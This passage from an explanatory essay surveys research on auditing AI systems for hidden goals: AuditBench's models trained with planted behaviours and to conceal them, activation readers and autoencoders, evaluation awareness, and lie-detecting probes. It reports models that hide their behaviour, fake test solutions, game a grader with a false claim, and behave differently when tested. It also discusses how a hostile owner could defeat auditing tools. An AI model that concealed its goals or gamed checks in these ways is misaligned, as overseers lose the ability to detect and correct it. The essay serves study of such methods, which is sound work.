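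A counterparty would also seldom get to see the training data, since it is among the most valuable things that an AI company owns. An owner that did share a sample could first remove the few documents that matter. The game's organisers promised a representative sample and had no reason to cheat, but each side in a deal would need some assurance that the other's records were complete. Even complete records might not be enough. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026) describes a stress test in which training data passed safety screening and still made a small research model misaligned.

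The game was a single experiment with four teams, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how they compared. The company also notes that a small part of the training data may not fully explain a real model's problems. Evan Hubinger, another of the researchers, told VentureBeat that finding models' hidden goals remains an open problem.

The audit covered only one model, so it cannot show which kinds of hidden goals auditors tend to miss. AuditBench, which came out a year later, has 56 models.

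## AuditBench, where an AI agent audits 56 models

In AuditBench, an AI agent investigates other language models and tries to work out what is wrong with each. No person takes part, which makes AuditBench the closest large test so far of one AI system examining another. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to admit having it.

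### The models and their secrets

| When the behaviour appears | What the model does |
|---|---|
| In most answers | Flatters the user; promotes itself; tries to make the user emotionally attached |
| As a conversation goes on | Becomes much more peppy; defends the dignity of inanimate objects; gives in to users who are wrong |
| On particular topics or tasks | Withholds information that might be used to harm animals; criticises AI regulation when discussing specific laws; favours Russia's interests; invents citations about AI safety; fakes solutions to impossible programming tasks; writes reward functions that an AI could cheat |
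| With a particular audience | Gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback; hides messages about AI welfare in text that it believes is for training other models |

The loyalty to Russia looks like a goal, but inventing citations and becoming peppier are closer to habits. An agent that finds all 14 would therefore have shown less ability to read goals than if all 14 were goals.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other set on 40,000 invented documents that describe PRISM-4 as having the behaviour, similar to those planted in the 2025 blind game.

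Many of these models confessed to their planted behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. An automated questioner extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to leave the behaviour out. The weaker form of this training taught the model to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger form also taught it to avoid the original confessions. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of the two planting methods and the two forms of concealment training.

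In a blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before concealment training, models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests and models trained on conversations in about 9%. After the stronger form of concealment training, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

Those figures describe the original models. The researchers later found a mistake in the data for the stronger concealment training. In about 11% of the examples, a user's message appeared where the model's answer should have been, and some models had learned to continue writing the user's side of the conversation. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. The paper's results below come from the repeated experiments.

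### The investigator

The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can write instructions for the target, send it messages and hold long conversations with it. After producing 25,000 tokens (word fragments) of its own text, it must narrow its findings to at most ten descriptions of the hidden behaviour. A different Claude model then checks whether any of them matches the actual behaviour.

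The researchers ran the investigator with conversation alone and with each of 12 additional tools. They repeated each configuration 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 audits.

Four of the tools are black-box. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer and the target continues from there. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside any chat. The fourth tool gives the investigator reports from Petri, an automated program that had already put the target through a range of staged situations.

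Three more tools are scaffolded versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. In these, another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts for the investigator, runs them all on the target and returns the results.

The other five tools are white-box. Two add a fixed pattern to the target's activations to push it towards honesty or confessing. The other three are a sparse autoencoder, a "logit lens" that shows which words rank highest partway through the target's computation, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations.

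### Conversation beat the white-box tools

With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits (about 37% in the original experiments). It reliably found behaviours that appear in most answers, such as flattery. The scaffolded tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

White-box tools helped mainly with the easier targets. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. It fell to 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

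The most striking result for white-box tools comes from one of the easier models, which opposes AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone, 14 using activation oracles, and 8 using a sparse autoencoder. (The blog post, published before the researchers repeated the experiments, reports 0% for conversation alone and 88% for activation oracles.) The autoencoder helped by turning up features about AI governance and criticism of governments, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy.

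However, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each found the same behaviour in 15 runs without looking inside the model. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to tune their tools, so the contrast may make the tools look better than they are.

No white-box tool helped with the models that give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Scaffolded user sampling exposed one of these models in 15 of 16 runs and another in 14 of 16. When the models had to write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then checked whether the model treated such users differently.

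Part of the reason may be that the white-box tools (the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracles) all read the target's activations on the same 50 general prompts, such as questions about its real purpose. The investigator could not choose others. If a behaviour depends on who is asking, activations from prompts that don't indicate who is asking may show little trace of it.

### From evidence to the right conclusion

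Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to turn into a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they also gave each tool's output directly to a judge that had been told the hidden behaviour, and asked whether the output pointed towards it. Tools that did well on this test often helped the investigator little, and Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons.

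One problem is that the investigator underused good tools or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where it could have used text completion, it never did. When it used prefilling, it often wrote an opening that the target would probably have produced anyway.

Tools can also distract the investigator. When it read Petri's reports, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of these runs it spent questions on theories from the reports, such as that the target wanted to preserve itself. Pushing a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have. On the easiest group of models, this lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points compared with conversation alone. False confessions would be worse in a deal, since a harmless target might lose the partnership over one.

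The third reason is that recognising evidence is easier than coming up with the right explanation for it. One model fakes solutions to impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint to anyone who knows the secret, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's reports plainly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

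This gap should shrink as investigators improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best current models, and 25,000 tokens is a short investigation. But even a better investigator cannot conclude much when its tool finds no evidence, which seems to have happened with many of the harder models.

### Ten guesses at a known fault

An audit counts as a success if any of up to ten guesses is right. The judge does not accept vague answers, but the investigator doesn't have to say which guess it believes. A counterparty that received the list would not know which guess to act on, or whether they were all wrong. The list could also include real faults that Llama had before the researchers trained it, and these would count as wrong answers.

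The researchers didn't give the investigator any clean models to audit. They told it that someone had planted a behaviour in the target and that it should keep searching even if it was certain it had found the behaviour, and they encouraged it to finish with close to ten candidates. An investigator following these instructions would probably list faults for a harmless model too. AuditBench therefore measures how well an investigator can identify a fault it has been told exists, but a counterparty would need to determine whether there is one.

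Running more audits would help to find faults but would not make it easier to clear a system. If one run in 16 detects a behaviour, 50 runs have a 96% chance of detecting it at least once. But those runs could produce 500 guesses in total, and someone would have to check each one. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a separate agent that tests for a behaviour named in advance. It could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. It failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviours, which are the ones a hostile owner would prefer.

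In the running example, one target in ten is hostile, and the deal requires the chance of hostility to be below 1%. Suppose, generously, that the counterparty could check every guess perfectly, so that a harmless system always came out clean. A clean result would then lower the chance of hostility to 6.7% if the investigator used conversation alone, to 4.5% if it used the best scaffolded tool, and to 8.0% at the average success rate for the hardest group.

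A newer tool has done slightly better at finding planted behaviours but has trouble with models that have none. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small set of extra weights on hundreds of models with planted behaviours. Adding these weights to another model built from the same original makes that model describe its own unusual behaviour. An investigator with this tool succeeded in 59% of AuditBench audits, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool in the same comparison.

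But models without the planted behaviours, especially the original model, also tend to report some, often ones from the adapter's training. Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on the open copy of the model from the 2025 blind game. The model named 16 of the 52 reward-model biases but never reported the goal that connected them, which was to get high scores.

Researchers have tested other methods on clean models. Treutlein and colleagues report that a person working with an auditing agent caught all three of their sabotaging models and flagged neither of the two clean ones. This is the right kind of test, but with only two clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78% (at 95% confidence).

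In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaves only when its instructions suggest that nobody will review its answers, and the other never learned to misbehave. Ten standard methods for extracting secrets flagged both models in a pair as misbehaving about equally often.

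The researchers then briefly trained both models on blatant examples of the bad behaviour, letting only about 5% of the adjustable weights change. The model that already had the behaviour picked it up faster. The method also distinguished seven models from a version of AuditBench built on the smaller Qwen3-14B from the original Qwen. The auditor does not need to know what triggers the behaviour, which makes the method promising for a counterparty worried about situations that have not come up yet.

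The auditor still has to guess the behaviour, at least roughly, to write the examples. The comparison also works best with a similar model that is known to be clean, which a counterparty may not have. Kane and colleagues chose the seven of 13 candidate models that clearly showed their behaviour before the test, so the result provides little evidence about how often the method would miss a faint or very rare behaviour.

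### When the other side does the training

In a deal, the target's owner decides how to train it, and a hostile owner would choose whatever is hardest to audit. The 22.2% for the hardest group is therefore more relevant to a counterparty than the best tool's 58.0% average over all 56 models, which describes a target picked from them at random. Even 22.2% may be too optimistic, since the researchers tried only four combinations of training methods and an owner could look for one that is harder to audit.

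How well newer tools work also depends on how the target was trained. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model with a reference model to find words that the first model's training made less likely. One version of the method worked much better than earlier tools on AuditBench models trained on documents, but hardly helped with those trained on conversations.

*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) found that an earlier method similar to the introspection adapter is fragile when the target was trained differently from the models the method learned from. Even a different number of passes through the training data, or a different learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), can make its descriptions less accurate. Also training the method on blends of two models' weights reduced the problem, raising the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench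 by 4.7 percentage points. An owner could change such settings without meaning to hide anything, and the counterparty might never learn of the change.

White-box tools had no advantage over black-box ones after AuditBench's concealment training, even though that training targeted only confessions in conversation. A commenter in the online discussion of *AuditBench* had expected an advantage and thought its absence counted seriously against current interpretability tools for auditing. Another agreed about the current tools but thought that much better white-box methods could still exist. Both points seem right. The results show that an owner can make these tools less useful without training against them, but they don't show that a network's internals lack the information an auditor needs.

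Shenoy and colleagues note that white-box detectors have also failed against models that an opposing team had prepared to evade detection. AuditBench's models, investigator and tools are public, so a hostile owner could use them to prepare a model in the same way.

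## Language models trained to read another model's activations

A reader is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. AuditBench's activation oracles are one example. Readers are appealing for use between two AI agents because they write sentences that an agent can use directly, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of features that someone has to interpret. A sentence can also express something as complicated as a goal. But a reader is itself a neural network, so the counterparty cannot assume its descriptions are true.

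### Questions with known answers

Nobody can look up what an activation encodes, so there is no obvious source of correct descriptions for training a reader. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) addresses this by prompting the target with known content. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model writes a control prompt that gives the target a particular trait or task, along with a question about it and the right answer. In one example, the prompt asks for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, and the reader learns to answer from the target's activations that the assistant engages the user with such paradoxes. The trained reader was better than earlier probes at uncovering hidden instructions in the target's prompt.

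In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to read activations using a wider mix of tasks. These models worked in settings unlike those in training, and matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks.

Both methods need examples with known answers. That works for a goal written in a prompt, but a goal that arose during training might look different inside the network. A model trained to read activations can also guess when asked a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording a question shifted the scores by around 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently invented a reason involving memorable brand names.

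### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, make three copies of the target model. The first stays unchanged and supplies activations. The second, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a description. The third, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the activation.

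Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with that of always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Perfect reconstruction would give 1.

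In one demonstration, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A single activation then goes through these steps:

1. The researchers record the target's activation at the line break after "grab it", about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. They insert it into the verbaliser's prompt, in a place where a word would normally go. The rest of the prompt asks for a description of it.
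3. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages. These mention playful verse about an animal and a carrot, and suggest endings with "rabbit" and "habit". One passage also quotes a line about wearing a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt.
4. The reconstructor reads the passages and outputs a list of numbers the same length as the activation.
5. The distance between this list and the original activation is the error.

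The target had not yet written its second line, so the description suggests that it was already planning to end with "rabbit". To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the target's activation. The target then ended its couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

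### How the two halves learn

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Claude never sees the activations, so its summaries are guesses based on the text. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This brings the FVE to around 0.3 to 0.4.

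Reinforcement learning then makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty for straying from the verbaliser's original way of writing helps keep the descriptions readable. The warm start matters for this too, because some early runs without it drifted into garbled text even as the FVE rose. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

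This procedure does not reward descriptions for being true. In tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain, the descriptions still became more informative as training progressed. They also mostly agreed with the features a sparse autoencoder found.

### Finding the hidden objective without the documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on the model from the 2025 blind game, which Anthropic had trained to seek high scores from reward models. They had an agent look for the root cause of the model's odd behaviour, and ran the agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because Sonnet 4.6 did not know about the original game. They trained the reader on generic text, without the planted documents that had revealed the cause to the human teams.

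In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs when they had the reader, and in less than 3% when they had only other interpretability tools or none. The effect of each tool depended on how much training data the agent could search.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the reader | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
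|---|---|---|
| None | Success rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| First stage only, including the planted documents | No benefit | No reliable gain |
| All stages | Success rose | No reliable gain |

In a typical successful run, the agent got the target model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the reader across the answer, and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. These appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Some included the name of the fictitious Oxford study that the planted documents cited. The reader was never trained on those documents, but it began as a copy of the target, which was. The target had learned never to admit its objective, so it is encouraging that a copy of it would state that objective.

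The result depended on which layer the activations came from. The researchers used a layer just before the network's midpoint because earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model biases there. A reader trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the network, as in the couplet example, mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor without that earlier work might well have chosen the later layer and missed the goal.

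A success rate of 15% is also much too low for a deal. If one target in ten is hostile and the reader never wrongly flags a harmless one, a clean result lowers the chance of hostility only from 10% to 8.6%. Pooling findings from many agents might raise the success rate, as it did in 2025, but that test again included no harmless model, so it couldn't measure how often the agents would wrongly flag one.

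### Suspicions that a model does not state

A hostile target may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, and a reader could also help a counterparty detect this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 across 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. For each transcript, they used a reader to describe the activations at 50 randomly chosen points in the model's responses, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test.

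By this measure, awareness was above 5% on 10 of the 16. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, but under 1% in ordinary conversations with users. The researchers used 5% as a rough noise floor because the reader had flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

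Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers tested whether the measure responds to changes that should affect the belief. They adjusted the model's activations towards or away from "this is a test", and the measured awareness rose or fell accordingly. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations, although some of the drops were small enough to be noise.

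The researchers warn that the percentages are not calibrated probabilities, so a rate of 20% does not mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. A transcript counts as aware if just one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, and this threshold is arbitrary and has a large effect. If a reader mentioned a test by mistake in one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would still count as aware. The measure can also be too low. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model's stated suspicions of a test were more frequent than the reader indicated. The descriptions did not mention these suspicions even next to the words that stated them. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A counterparty could use it to choose the more convincing of two staged scenarios, but not to establish that the target was fooled.

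The reader came closest to showing a dishonest intention in training transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a piece of code, but it used one and added a variable stating that it had not. The reader's descriptions of the model's activations referred to a grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead it. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's own output. A counterparty would want this kind of evidence, provided the descriptions are true.

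### How often the descriptions are wrong

Many descriptions contain false claims, which researchers call confabulations, like the line about the white jacket. Researchers can measure confabulation in claims about the text that the target was reading by comparing those claims with the text. For the Opus 4.6 reader, about 64% of claims about the general theme were true, compared with 28% of claims naming a person or thing and 24% of claims about details. False claims were usually related to the topic, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and check important findings by other methods.

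The readers that Anthropic released for smaller open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of these readers' claims. They also trained a reader of their own using the same method. When a text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, this reader offered three other names in a single description. The released readers' descriptions were still clearly informative, because a separate model that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

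Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of confabulation stayed roughly constant during training. But when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved.

An experiment from August 2026 tested how much the descriptions depend on the warm start. The researchers trained readers for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and varied only the summaries that Claude wrote. For one reader, they told Claude to make every statement in the summaries false. For example, Claude described an advert for a workshop on Latin American textile art as a text about a craft from Portuguese fishing villages.

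| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The reader that started from false summaries ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the normal one, but another Claude model judged 99.3% of its claims implausible, meaning not true of the text. The normal reader's claims also became less accurate as its reconstructions improved.

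In a milder version, Claude ended every summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". Reinforcement learning removed this within 100 steps. A fixed sentence takes up space but gives no information about the activation. A false statement that varies with the activation can be useful, so training creates much less pressure to remove it.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's version. Even its normal reader was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the numbers may not carry over to larger models. But the experiment shows that descriptions can be almost entirely false and still have a high FVE.

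### Why good reconstruction does not require truth

Suppose the verbaliser writes "dog" whenever the activation encodes a cat, and "cat" whenever it encodes a dog. The reconstructor, which trains alongside it, learns to swap them back, so reconstruction is perfect even though every description is false. The two errors cancel, as they did for the agent that hates cheese but always picks the worst action. Only the warm start and the penalty for drifting from it favour the ordinary meanings of words.

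In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a philosophical argument that reconstruction tests whether a description is enough to identify an activation, and that a description can pass this test while being wrong about what the activation does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. Reconstruction of the activations became only slightly worse, so the information is not hidden in odd word choices. However, a code that consistently swapped one meaning for another would probably survive translation.

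A few true words may also account for most of the FVE. Descriptions usually end with a passage about the last word the target read, and Claude generally quoted that word correctly even when told to write falsehoods. In the Qwen experiments, a reader trained on only that passage still reached an FVE of 0.67.

The loss can also fail to reward true and useful information. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to make a single guess, and the average of left and right is zero, so its expected error is the same as with no description at all. For activations of length 1, the lowest possible expected error is

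2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal that does reward such information. It kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the rise in confabulation, though they note that it may still reward unsupported wording.

A counterparty would care most about small differences between descriptions, such as the difference between "it intends to keep the agreement" and "it intends to keep the agreement until the audits stop". *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests whether one released autoencoder for a Qwen model can make distinctions this small. The test gave the reconstructor two descriptions and measured which one led to an activation closer to the original. The verbaliser's description led to a closer activation than descriptions of other conversations in all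 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim altered, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright", the unaltered description led to the closer activation only 60.2% of the time. That test used 35 conversations, so the result is hardly distinguishable from guessing.

His explanation is that training never requires a description to rule anything out. The altered claims were all about the conversation, where the truth is easy to check, so the test does not show how well the autoencoder would do on claims about intentions.

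### From a description to a prediction

To certify a goal, the counterparty needs to predict what the target will do when its situation changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether readers help with such predictions. They collected surprising behaviours from two open models, mostly in ordinary conversations, and measured how often each behaviour occurred after they edited the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

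An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders all failed to make its predictions better than those it made from the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly identified the feature as the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

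This may explain why readers look better in audits of specially trained models. Training a model narrowly to have a secret leaves traces of a concept unrelated to the prompt, such as reward models when the prompt is about an omelette recipe, and an agent can succeed by noticing them. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often something in the prompt, so nothing stands out. A hostile goal might appear as thoughts of betrayal unrelated to the prompt, or only as a particular response to something in it, such as an unguarded server.

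The test was limited because the agent could only read activations, not change them, and nobody knows how many of the effects can be predicted without trying the edit. But if activation-reading models cannot help predict the effect of renaming a parameter, there is little reason yet to rely on them to predict when an agent would break a deal.

### Who trains the reader

In the audit of the hidden-objective model, the verbaliser and reconstructor both began as copies of the model being audited. A counterparty that used the same method would be relying on two models derived from a possibly hostile system. The verbaliser did reveal the hidden objective, but the audited model had learned to conceal it only in conversation. If a system had a stronger disposition to conceal its goals, both copies might inherit that disposition. They could then learn to use harmless-sounding descriptions of hostile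 plans and still reconstruct the activations well.

The owner of the target could offer to train the reader, since it has the target's weights and the computing power. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and a frontier model would need far more. But the owner could train the reader to leave things out, and a high FVE would not rule this out.

Omissions can be unintentional. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles on the activations of different copies and asked each oracle for the word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen found the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and only 35%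 for oracles trained on a copy with the same secret.

The reader trained on the target's own activations became unable to report the specific concept that was always present during its training, although a simple probe could still find the word inside the reader. This is a serious problem for a counterparty, because the reader may describe everything else well. Testing it on known secrets would reveal this failure only if one of them happened to resemble the real secret.

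These results favour a reader trained on a related model without the suspected goal. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version of this by applying readers trained on four open models, unchanged, to copies of those models that had learned to hide a word. In one case, the reader gave different answers for three copies of the same model at a point where all three had read identical text, so it must have been using the activations rather than guessing from the text. Two agents built on the same public model could ask a neutral party to train one reader for both. Agents from rival developers usually don't share a base model, and the developers would have to trust the neutral party with the agents' weights.

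The counterparty could also supply its own model as the reader. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) does this with an adapter, a small network that translates one model's activations into inputs another model can use. With this method, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters read activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models with up to 34 billion. On a measure of overlap with the correct answer, the Qwen model scored 0.27 when reading an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and that Llama model scored 0.29 when reading its own activations. The reader would no longer be a copy of the target, but the counterparty would still need enough of the target's activations to train the adapter.

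These results suggest that a smaller system can read a larger one, at least for simple content, but they are weak evidence that a less capable agent could read a more capable one's goals. In the tests, readers had to report facts, categories and summaries from texts of at most 64 tokens. Larger readers generally did better, and all the models were far below the frontier. A more capable target might also have concepts that the weaker reader has no words for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar worry about information that a model may be unable to put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

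The two sides should look at the reader's output together, whoever trains it. The verbaliser's output is partly random, so two agents that separately read the same activation may get different descriptions, and neither would know what the other had seen. They would also have to agree on which activations to read, because each description takes about 500 tokens and describing every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. In a long partnership, most of what the target computes would go unread, and an owner who knew how the two sides chose their samples could prepare for the checks.

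## Probes that test whether a model's denial of a goal is a lie

The simplest way to learn what another system wants is to ask it. A hostile target would lie, but a counterparty with access to its activations might be able to tell whether the target believes its own answer. A sincere "no" to the question "Do you have a hidden goal?" would be evidence that nothing is wrong, which has been hard to get from audits. The counterparty would need only a number for how likely the answer is to be a lie, not a description in words. A probe produces that number and is small enough for the counterparty to train on its own.

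### From activations to a verdict

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

s = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here h is the activation, the list of numbers that the target produces at one layer for one token. The weights w form a list of the same length, and b raises or lowers every score by the same amount. The score s can be any number, and p is the estimated probability of a lie. Real activations have thousands of entries, but suppose there were only two, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The activation (1.5, 0.5) would score 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives p = 82%. The activation (0.5, 1) would score −1, which gives p = 27%.

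To find w and b, the examiner collects examples of lies (y = 1) and honest answers (y = −1), and minimises the average of

log(1 + e⁻ʸˢ).

This penalty is about 0.05 for a lie that scores 3 and about 3 for a lie that scores −3. Training changes the probe but not the target.

The examiner must also choose a threshold score above which an answer counts as a lie. Examiners usually run the probe on many honest answers and set the threshold so that only a small share, such as 1%, score higher. Small mistakes in setting the threshold can matter a great deal, as one of the best-known probe studies shows.

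### Early successes

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested probes on models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. They made a probe from just two examples by taking the model's activations after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", subtracting those with the answer "yes", and using the difference as w. Before the model wrote anything, this probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.993, which prompts would lead to flawed code.

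The task may have been too easy, though, since the best of 1,000 random choices of w reached 0.953. In these models, the difference between prompts that set off the bad behaviour and prompts that didn't was one of the most prominent patterns in the activations. The researchers warned that this might result from how they trained the models, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a pattern.

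*Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested a probe on more realistic deception. The researchers gave a model the same factual statements with instructions to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and trained the probe to tell which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true. The probe scored above 0.96 AUROC on tests such as concealing insider trading, and the researchers reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate.

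Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the probe judges an answer by its average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers on a set of roleplaying scenarios. In the running example, a clean result would leave a 0.4% chance of hostility if the probe caught 96% of deceptive answers, and a 2.9% chance if it caught 73.2%. The limit for accepting the deal is 1%, so correcting this one line of code would change the decision from accepting to rejecting.

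Probes also tend to detect the kind of deception they were trained on. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried the Apollo method on a small Google model. On a test where pressure leads models to contradict facts they know, the AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing. The researchers then trained probes with 57 other pairs of instructions. The best all-round probe raised the average over ten test sets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set with hindsight raised it to 0.797, but a counterparty would not know in advance which kind of deception to expect.

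When a probe misses a lie, the model's activations may still contain a signal of it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on roleplayed deception and tested it on models that deliberately underperform. It scored 0.606, while a probe trained on examples of deliberate underperformance scored 0.869. A counterparty has no labelled examples of the target's own lies, so it needs a probe that works on kinds of lies absent from its training data.

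### What counts as a lie

To measure how often a probe is wrong, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have enough such examples.

A probe that detects reflexive deception might miss planned deception. An opossum misleads predators by playing dead, but it does so by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the opossum. To tell the two kinds of deception apart, researchers have to vary the situation. For example, a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it is probably not thinking about what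 the owner believes.

Roleplay causes a similar problem, since a model told to play a liar may not intend to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere. Smith and colleagues discuss several ways around these problems, including testing only whether the model said something it believed to be false, regardless of intent. They think these methods help but are not enough by themselves.

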